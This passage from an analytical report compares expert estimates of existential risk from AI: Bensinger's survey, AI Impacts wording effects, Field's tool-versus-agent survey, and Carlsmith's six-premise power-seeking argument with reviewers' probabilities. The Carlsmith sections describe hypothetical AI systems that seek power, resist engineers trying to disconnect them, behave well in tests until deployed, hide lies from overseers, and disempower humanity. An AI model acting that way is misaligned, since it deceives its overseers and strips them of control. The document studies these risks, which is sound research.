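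For some respondents, the gap between the two answers depends almost entirely on how they read the questions. The OpenAI respondent said that if the 10,000 researchers built the first AGI themselves, instead of handing over a blueprint, the answer to the research question would be about the same as the answer on misalignment. An FHI strategy researcher gave 10% for the research question and 50% for misalignment, but had included futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. They would have put misalignment at about 15% on the narrow reading they considered most plausible, which cuts the gap from 40 points to 5.

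The risk people attributed to too little research was not always part of the risk they attributed to misalignment. Five people gave a higher number to too little research than to misalignment. One of them thought that a massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination, including some that could lead to nuclear war. Another had in mind dangers from AI that have technical solutions but are not alignment problems. So we also can't divide 30% by 40% and conclude that research would remove three-quarters of the risk from misalignment.

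### What the very high answers mean

Seven respondents put both answers at 50% or above and within 5 points of each other. Of the two who worked at MIRI, one gave 96% for too little research and 98% for misalignment, and the other gave 98% and 96%. If the respondents read the research question as Bensinger intended, their answers imply that they thought alignment was achievable with enough research, even though such high numbers might look like a belief that it is impossible.

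Humanity can lose value through too little research only if more research would have helped. The answer to the research question is therefore a lower limit on how likely the huge effort was to work:

P(loss from too little research) ≤ P(the huge effort would have made the future much better)

Someone who answers 96% must think there was at least a 96% chance that 2 million researcher-years would have made the future much better. That leaves at most 4% for worlds in which the effort would not have helped, whether because alignment is impossible or for any other reason. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible would answer close to zero on the research question and high on the misalignment question. The closest pair of answers in the spreadsheet is 20% and 90%, from a respondent who did not say the problem was impossible but thought humanity needed a major effort on a much broader set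 of things, with technical research as one necessary part.

The catastrophe that the two MIRI respondents expected is almost entirely institutional under this report's definitions, because more time and effort would have prevented it. That classification depends on setting the standard of care extraordinarily high. If the standard were two years of careful work, the same respondents might well call most of the danger technical. The threshold model makes this dependence explicit.

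Even the inference about the huge effort is somewhat uncertain, because not every respondent used Bensinger's example as the standard. A third MIRI respondent, who gave 50% and 70%, imagined alignment research going "much better" than expected, but not an ideal civilizational effort.

### How reliable the numbers are

The response rate was about 38%, but the count of 117 recipients is approximate, partly because OpenAI's share is a guess at how many people in an 85-person Slack channel fit the description. People with strong views may have been more willing to reply. Bensinger also warned that respondents might have adjusted their answers because they knew he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on AI risk. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, so they were not heavily overrepresented unless many of those who left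 the question blank also worked there.

The answers were also unstable. The Berkeley respondent said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move their numbers by tens of percentage points. Another had spent about three minutes on the question. The person who gave ranges chose 10% to 50% for too little research and 10% to 90% for misalignment, because their probabilities varied within those limits. With individual answers this unstable, a 10-point gap between two averages is weak evidence of anything except which average is higher.

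Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on severe harms, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and warned against quoting the survey as an expert prediction of a 30% chance of doom. One commenter wondered whether some respondents had misread the questions as asking how likely a loss of value would be *if* humanity did too little research, or *if* AI systems were misaligned. Their answers would then be conditional estimates, which leave out the chance of the condition itself, so an answer of 96% would be weak evidence about whether the huge effort would work. Another commenter, who knew a researcher with estimates that high, expected that the respondents who gave the highest answers meant them.

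Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question, but only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations did. His respondents were still more pessimistic than those in a similar survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, where the median probability of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI was 10%.

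### How much the wording matters

A much larger survey shows how easily wording can distort a split by cause. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each version went to a different random group:

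| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the question about losing control had the higher median estimate in both years. Nobody answered both questions, so the inconsistency is between groups rather than within any researcher's answers. Naming a specific mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same pattern in other settings and call it the conjunction fallacy.

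The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more when asked about AI advances, and 51% did when asked about loss of control. Because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, this 4-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by about 3 points, a modest effect, though more than chance would usually produce with samples of 1,321 and 661 people.

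Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. Framing probably affects AI researchers less when they answer questions about their own field, but only 15% of those invited took the AI Impacts survey, and Grace and colleagues don't regard them as skilled forecasters.

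Bensinger's respondents saw both questions together, so they could check that their two answers made sense as a pair. But everyone got the same version, so nobody can tell how much the wording of either question affected their answers.

The AI Impacts figures are also three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its *FAQ* of October 2025 described the results as coming soon. Others have asked modified versions of its broad question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among attendees before a Harvard event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which might lead people to assume that nobody would try to prevent the harm. But they had also changed the answer format and polled a self-selected audience more than two years later, so the effect of that word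 is unknown.

### Tools and agents

Splitting catastrophe estimates by cause can show what a person fears, but it doesn't explain why others don't share that fear. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, on how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

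The answers formed two clusters. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner.

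These disagreements are mostly about how hard the technical problem is. An expert who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to worry about a rushed launch, because a mistake would be easy to correct. In the threshold model, this expert puts nearly all the probability on alignment needing little work, in which case haste adds almost nothing to the risk.

Field's survey could hardly have found a divide over institutions, because none of its nine statements addressed whether developers would be careful. Respondents raised such concerns in the optional comments instead. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow structural harms such as inequality. Respondents could also disagree with the statement about turning AI off because they thought a capable system would resist, or that a company profiting from it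 would leave it on.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

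The evidence for a causal link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried may also read more about safety. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of which warned about advanced technology, then asked about their beliefs again. Their views barely changed. Reading one short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but the result does not support the hope that a quick explanation would settle the disagreement.

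The sample limits all of these findings. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey, and only about 9% were safety researchers.

### What better questions would ask

Two survey questions can separate the effect of haste from that of technical difficulty only if they cover the same outcome but specify different levels of care. Several recent surveys do part of this.

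*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to separating technical from institutional failure. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual, but only five with mitigations. The design is sound, but counting the risks above 10% treats a fall from 11% to 9% the same as a fall from 50% to 1%. The threshold for a catastrophe, about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is also far below an existential one.

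*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans, so the 8-point difference reflects more powerful systems as well as less time to prepare for them.

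When people must choose a single main cause, the options can also overlap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) listed both loss of control and competitive pressure, although competition could cause developers to lose control. Many surveys don't ask about causes. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but its results don't show how much of that risk more care would prevent.

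A better set of questions would fix one outcome, such as an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI before 2100, and change the assumptions one at a time. The answers here are invented:

| How likely is the catastrophe if... | Answer |
|---|---|
| events take the course you expect? | 60% |
| every leading developer must spend at least two careful years on safety before building a system capable of takeover? | 45% |
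| researchers first complete 2 million researcher-years of work, but developers may ignore it? | 30% |
| researchers complete the same work, and developers must use it whatever the cost? | 10% |

By the two-year standard, haste adds 15 points to this person's risk. Research alone would remove 30 points. Making developers use that research would remove another 20, which covers both solutions they would neglect and solutions that would leave them unable to compete. The last 10 points are the risk of technical failure that would remain even with a very high level of care.

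In Bensinger's survey, the same person would have answered roughly 30% for too little research and 60% for misalignment, and so would someone whose last answer was 28% instead of 10%. Bensinger's two questions therefore can't distinguish the first person, who thinks that negligent developers are the main obstacle once the research exists, from the second, who thinks that even obedient developers would usually fail.

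The questions would also need to specify whether developers may decide not to build the system, and they should describe care as imposed from outside, for example by a treaty. If respondents learn only that developers were careful, they may infer that frightening warnings prompted the care, and so that alignment was unusually hard. Their answers would then reflect that guess as well as the effect of care.

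## Incentives and alignment difficulty as separate premises in Carlsmith's argument

One person can estimate the probability of catastrophe by writing out the steps that lead to it, giving each step a probability and multiplying, instead of surveying many people about causes. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does this for one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic.

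Carlsmith's argument has six premises, including one about incentives and one about the difficulty of alignment. These two premises don't measure institutional and technical failure separately, because the incentives premise is mostly about what kind of technology is useful and the difficulty premise is partly about how developers behave.

### The six premises

The report concerns AI systems with three properties:

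- **Advanced capability**: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning**: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness**: their model of the world is good enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems. The Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't qualify because, although it plans, its model of the world covers only the Go board.

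A misaligned system can do harm without threatening humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. The system would be far more dangerous if it also hacked other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it. Power helps with almost any objective, so he expects an APS system with the wrong objective to seek power by default.

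The argument runs up to the year 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
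| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note without new figures for the separate premises.

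These numbers are imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The total also reflects his doubt, in 2021, about whether APS systems would arrive by 2070. For a reader who now takes the first two premises as true, the other four multiply to about 10%.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the premises depend on one another. Carlsmith gives trillion-dollar damage a 65% probability only because he has already assumed that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use.

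Incentives and difficulty are linked in the same way. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises and leaves incentives out. He then gives the difficulty premise 35% instead of 40%, because a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive if nobody has much reason to want it. The two figures imply that he would give the premise only about 15% in a world without strong incentives (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%), even though the alignment problem itself could be the same there.

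### Reasons to build agents

By "incentives", Carlsmith means reasons to build APS systems at all. Nobody has to be negligent for this premise to be true. He gives three reasons to expect it:

- Planning and strategic awareness are useful for many of the things people want done, such as running a company or a research program.
- Training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task, even if the task itself needs no planning.
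- These abilities may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants them.

He counts all three as incentives and explains why with an example about furniture. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material to make them from, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that planning is less useful than it seems. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that people might once have assumed driving requires. Collections of specialized systems might handle most of the tasks that seem to require an agent.

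The incentives premise mostly describes technology and demand. It depends slightly on developers' conduct, since developers who recognized the danger of APS systems might choose to build something else. It doesn't measure technical failure, because we can't infer from strong incentives to build agents whether careful developers could make those agents safe.

### Attractive to whom?

The difficulty premise is that it is much harder to build a system that would not seek power in unintended ways if developers deployed it than to build one that would seek power this way but looks good enough that somebody wants to deploy it anyway.

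Developers differ in how good a system must look before they will deploy it. One that is trying to beat a rival by a month will find more dangerous systems attractive than one that insists on years of testing. Carlsmith's reasons for choosing 40% include judgements about how developers will behave. He expects regulation, liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm to discourage them from deploying systems they have doubts about. But he also expects some developers to overestimate their control over a very profitable system, and others, with competitors close behind, to deploy one knowing that it may be misaligned.

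Building safe systems also depends on how developers behave. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if it would not seek power in any physically possible situation, and practically aligned if it does not seek power in the situations it actually encounters. Developers can work toward practical alignment by limiting what a system can do, monitoring it and controlling what it encounters, but careless developers will do less of this.

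Carlsmith thinks full alignment would be very difficult with methods like those of 2021, but he finds it much harder to judge how difficult practical alignment would be. A premise about full alignment would come closer to measuring the technical problem. But it would be less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because a system's disposition to seize power in some situation does no harm if that situation never arises.

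Deception is the main way a dangerous system might seem worth deploying to a careful developer. An APS system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well in tests until it is deployed. Carlsmith is unsure how common this would be, since the system would need to have long-term goals and be able to fool people who are looking for deception. His 40% therefore includes both cases in which AI systems deceive careful developers and cases in which careless developers convince themselves that a system is safe.

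Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), puts the premise at 95%, compared with 35% in Carlsmith's three-premise version. He thinks alignment only has to be too hard to finish after the first team has a sufficiently capable system and before somebody deploys one, which doesn't require it to be extraordinarily hard.

Soares also expects developers to deploy systems that look alarming. If a system drew up plans to kill everyone, he thinks its developers would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, despite warnings that this would only hide the problem. Carlsmith replied that such a discovery would cause much greater alarm, though he was less sure about subtler signs. Carlsmith also expects years of useful alignment work on systems advanced enough to reveal the real problem. Much of their disagreement over the difficulty premise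 is therefore about how much time developers will have and what they will do with it.

### Deployment and correction

Premise 4 requires damage of more than $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's doubts about it are mostly about how people and institutions will behave. He expects smaller accidents to come first, and people may respond to them adequately. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes this large. His one technical reason for doubt is that the misaligned systems may have limited abilities or plan over short periods.

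Carlsmith explains why people might use dangerous systems anyway by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than humans. They live in a laboratory and solve problems for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they got a good chance. If a new pandemic began and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, it would be hard not to use them. People who refused their help would lose elections, wars and business to people who accepted it. Some developers would probably go ahead even if most held back.

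Premise 5 concerns whether humanity can correct the failure before permanently losing control. Carlsmith calls early, containable failures "warning shots" and gives several reasons why they may not be enough. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it. Punishing a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that people can't detect. More capable systems may misbehave less often where people can see it, which would make the problem look solved. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, as countries have done with greenhouse gas emissions. But strong collective reactions do happen. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from human cloning.

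The chance of correction also depends on technical facts. If AI automates AI research and capabilities rise very quickly, even a competent society would have little time to react. If safe systems are much less capable than unsafe ones, people who rely on safe AI for defense will be at a disadvantage.

Premise 6 concerns values. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future after taking over might reject it, whatever they think about alignment or developers.

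### More haste, premise by premise

Suppose developers become hastier than Carlsmith expects. They test less and are quicker to deploy. The new probabilities here are invented:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Hastier developers | Effect of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 65% | They may arrive sooner, but this matters little with a deadline of 2070 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | Planning is as useful as before |
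| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive, unsafe ones | 40% | 55% | Developers accept systems they would once have rejected |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 80% | Developers ignore more warning shots |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50% | Developers are slower to withdraw systems that misbehave |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | The value of the outcome is the same |
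| **Total** | **5%** | **11%** | |

The incentives premise, which sounds the most institutional, doesn't move at all. The difficulty premise rises by 15 points, although alignment is no harder.

Now suppose developers behave as Carlsmith expects but alignment is harder than he thinks. Safe systems take longer to build, tests miss more problems, and misbehaving systems are harder to correct. The probabilities of the same three premises rise, possibly by the same amounts. Someone who saw only the six probabilities could not tell whether the 11% came from reckless developers or from a harder alignment problem.

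Haste can even make a later premise seem less likely. Suppose that, if premises 1 and 2 are true, there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, a 30% chance that it is moderate and a 40% chance that it is easy. Suppose also that ordinary developers find a misaligned system attractive in all of the hard cases and a third of the moderate ones. Premise 3 is then true 40% of the time, which matches Carlsmith's figure. If such a system leads to catastrophe in 30% of the hard cases and 10% of the moderate ones, the average chance of catastrophe when premise 3 is true is 25%, close to the product of his last three premises.

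If hasty developers find a misaligned system attractive in every moderate case, premise 3 becomes true 60% of the time. The added cases are all moderate, so the average chance of catastrophe when premise 3 is true falls from 25% to 20%. The combined probability of the last three premises therefore falls, even though the overall risk rises from 10% to 12%. To find the effect of haste, we would need to know which cases satisfy each premise, and the six probabilities don't include that information.

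### Objections to the chain

Soares also objects to the form of the argument. The "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a cautious probability and trusting the low product. Six premises at 95% each multiply to 74%, but six at 80% multiply to 26%, so reluctance to sound overconfident can cut the result by almost two-thirds. Soares thinks his own quick estimate of 77%, from three premises, was probably too low for this reason.

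Carlsmith discussed the problem in his report. He tried the argument with three premises instead of six, and also with premises about whether each step will be avoided, and estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 5% each time. He concedes that this is a weak check because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also points out that merging steps can hide how many separate things a catastrophe requires.

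The discussion continued on the Effective Altruism Forum under Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, thought that being about 95% sure there would be no such catastrophe by 2070 was "an awful lot of confidence". Gregory Lewis defended the method of splitting the question into steps. He wrote that forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that listing several plausible routes to disaster can also mislead by making disaster seem almost certain.

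A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. A system that nobody wanted to deploy might escape from a laboratory, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. In his replies to Soares, he added the possibility that alignment is easy but "we mess up anyway". That would be a purely institutional failure, and the six-premise chain leaves it out because the difficulty premise would be false. The 5% estimate therefore understates the risk from institutional failure in particular.

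The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose review appears in Carlsmith's collection *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), thinks forecasters should start with the outcome they want, much as players of a strategy board game look for positions from which they can expect to win. They would ask how humanity could reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, then estimate the chance of getting there. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it would succeed.

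This matters most when there are many developers. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of deploying a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A reader who pictures a single, typical developer would find that figure hard to believe. Lifland's approach also shifts attention toward institutions, because a stable state requires restraining the least careful developer.

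Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures in general would bring in too much, including misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which nobody deploys such systems, and said his report could have made this clearer. Lifland accepted the point about scope but maintained that forecasters still need to know which states would be stable.

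*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the same contrast more generally. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. In a disjunctive model that Soares published in 2022, any one of several conditions is enough. The form alone doesn't determine the risk estimate. If catastrophe requires all six premises, any one false premise prevents it by that route, so the same model can make either disaster or safety look like the outcome that can happen in many ways.

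Carlsmith treats the people who decide on deployment as a single mind that weighs profit, prestige and other benefits against the downsides of failure. He calls this a toy model and doesn't claim that real decisions work this way. Soares objects that he expects much more confusion, with people under pressure persuading themselves that a system looks safe. He compares developers' likely behavior to the wartime absurdity of *Catch-22* and cites the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence.

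Carlsmith agrees that the pandemic is instructive but says irrational behavior can also reduce risk. People are suspicious of new technologies, and a small accident can set off a very strong backlash. Rational developers can also be dangerous, because a company may keep the profits from a risky system while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. A reviewer who answered Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed their views more than any other part of the report.

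Whether developers are rational affects which interventions would help. Making companies pay for the harm they cause could restrain a developer that calculates its own interests correctly, but it would do less to restrain one that has convinced itself nothing can go wrong.

### Nature and competence

The split between problem profile and competence profile, which Carlsmith drew in his March 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, keeps the technical facts separate from how well people respond to them. The example with hard, moderate and easy alignment already has this form:

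| Problem profile | Probability | Catastrophe with ordinary developers | Catastrophe with hasty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate | 30% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Easy | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **10%** | **12%** |

Haste changes the chance of catastrophe for a given profile but not the probabilities of the three profiles. If the problem turned out to be harder than expected, the probabilities in the second column would shift toward "hard" and the rest of the table would stay the same. The table therefore separates the two changes much more cleanly than the six premises, where both raise the same three numbers. It can also include catastrophes in which alignment is easy but developers mishandle it, by replacing the zeros in the bottom row with higher numbers.

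The framework also handles the safety tax more clearly. One of Carlsmith's examples of a technical fact is how much competitiveness an AI agent loses if its developers keep its reasoning readable to humans. The size of that loss belongs to the problem profile, while developers' willingness to accept it is a matter of competence.

It also treats stopping as a success. Carlsmith distinguishes "victory", in which humanity avoids losing control and gets the main benefits of superintelligent AI, from "costly non-failure", in which it avoids losing control but gives up some of those benefits. Under this distinction, developers who can't solve alignment and refuse to build the dangerous system have not failed. An estimate leaves that case unclassified if it doesn't say whether being careful includes the option to stop.

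Competence in Carlsmith's sense includes safety progress as well as risk evaluation and capability restraint, so it requires more than care. A patient, cautious civilization might still make too little safety progress because nobody has had the right idea. A resulting catastrophe could be technical under the definitions of technical and institutional failure, yet it looks like a lack of competence in Carlsmith's framework.

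Carlsmith acknowledges other limits. Ranking problems from easy to hard is a simplification, because research into what happens inside AI systems might solve one problem and be useless for another. Making systems safe also overlaps with finding out whether they are safe. Competence is only partly under anyone's control, because one developer may be careful and well informed while another builds the dangerous system.

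The essay gives no probabilities. To calculate the risk under careful effort from this framework, someone would have to estimate how likely each problem profile is and how likely catastrophe would be under each one if developers met a stated level of care.

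## Which premises divided the reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith used six premises to estimate a 5% probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read a draft of his report and give their own probability for each premise. Their totals ranged from almost zero to more than three-quarters. Carlsmith published the first reviews in December 2021 and added Eli Lifland's in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023.

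The table lists the twelve public reviewers. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and "failures" means misaligned power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
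| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
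| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | No answer | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's six figures are quick guesses from his review. His overall estimate comes from a version with three premises.

### Comparing two reviewers

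Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44% and Leopold Aschenbrenner's to 0.52%, so Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times as large. To see which premises create the gap, divide Kokotajlo's answer by Aschenbrenner's for each premise. The six ratios multiply to 84, which means their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 84. Each premise's share of the gap is therefore

Share = log(ratio of the two answers) / log(ratio of the two products)

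| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 35% |
| Possible by 2070 | 77% | 25% | 3.08 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 15% |
| Difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.88 | 14% |
| Failures | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 7% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 3% |

A ratio is more useful here than a difference in percentage points. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's figure for disempowerment, his product would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, or 2 points. If Kokotajlo adopted Aschenbrenner's, his product would fall from 43.5% to 9.2%, or 34 points. The ratio is 4.75 in both cases, but the change in points depends on which reviewer changes his estimate, much as the share of a catastrophe's risk we attribute to each cause depends on the order in which we remove the causes.

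Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% is higher than the product of his premise probabilities. In his summary of the review, Carlsmith mentions a worry about the multiple-stage fallacy and an argument for deferring at least a little to pessimists. If we compare 65% with Aschenbrenner's product, about 8% of the gap doesn't come from any premise.

### Why Aschenbrenner expected people to keep control

Disempowerment accounts for the largest share, so Aschenbrenner's reasons for choosing 20% matter most, and several are about institutions. He argues in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions* that competition already restrains powerful agents with bad aims, and he counts China among them. A government facing a dangerous AI could stop shipments of computer chips or fire missiles at data centers. He also thinks societies are far too cautious about new technology, citing the coronavirus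 pandemic, when authorities suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers.

Other reasons are technical. Aschenbrenner expects people to have specialized AI systems that defend against hacking, and he thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another. He finds it implausible that many different systems would all deceive people for years.

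In replies printed in the same document, Carlsmith argues that these defenses depend on alignment. People can safely use one AI against another only if they can control the one they use. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Misaligned systems might hold each other in check and still leave people powerless, just as rivalry between humans does not empower chimpanzees. Carlsmith accepts that people might stay competitive for a while without aligned AI, for example by controlling computing power, but he thinks this would be a temporary fix, if it worked at all.

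So the 35% share for disempowerment combines a disagreement about how well people would respond with one about what tools they would have. Views on how easy it is to stop a dangerous AI also affect the share for catastrophe. Aschenbrenner thinks people would stop an AI with terrible goals, so any AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. His example is an AI that maximizes economic output and neglects opera. Someone who changed their mind about how easy such AIs are to stop would probably change their answers to both premises.

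Aschenbrenner also asked for something close to a split between technical and institutional failure. He wanted to know how much of the risk came from problems that a few more decades of technical work could solve, and how much from dangers that nobody could do much about. If most of the risk were unavoidable, he would rather work on other risks, such as China getting advanced AI first. Carlsmith agreed that the question was important but said it was outside his project's scope.

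### Comparing the whole group

Nine reviewers other than David Thorstad gave a figure for every premise, if we include Soares's quick guesses. They form 36 pairs, and each pair has its own split. The last column averages these splits, weighting each pair by the square of the gap between the logarithms of its two products, so that pairs who disagree more count for more:

| Premise | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Share of the disagreement |
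|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| Difficulty | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Possible by 2070 | 25% | 90% | 19% |
| Failures | 10% | 95% | 18% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Incentives | 50% | 100% | 4% |

Without Soares, incentives run from 50% to 90% and difficulty from 15% to 80%.

The reviewers mostly agreed that there would be strong reasons to build AI agents. They could still disagree about how carefully developers would build them, because the incentives premise is mainly about how useful such systems are.

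With so few reviewers, excluding one can change the result. Excluding Ben Garfinkel lowers the share for difficulty from 24% to 13%, and excluding the first anonymous reviewer instead lowers the share for failures from 18% to 12%. The share for incentives stays below 8% in both cases.

These two reviewers show why it is hard to infer causes from the overall estimates. They assign almost the same probability to reaching a trillion-dollar failure once the first two premises are true, but for different reasons. Garfinkel gives the difficulty premise 15% and the failures premise 50%, which multiply to 7.5%. Garfinkel thinks it may be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power. The anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gives 80% and 10%, which multiply to 8%. The engineer expects alignment to be hard but thinks that people will learn from early accidents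 and prevent the very costly ones.

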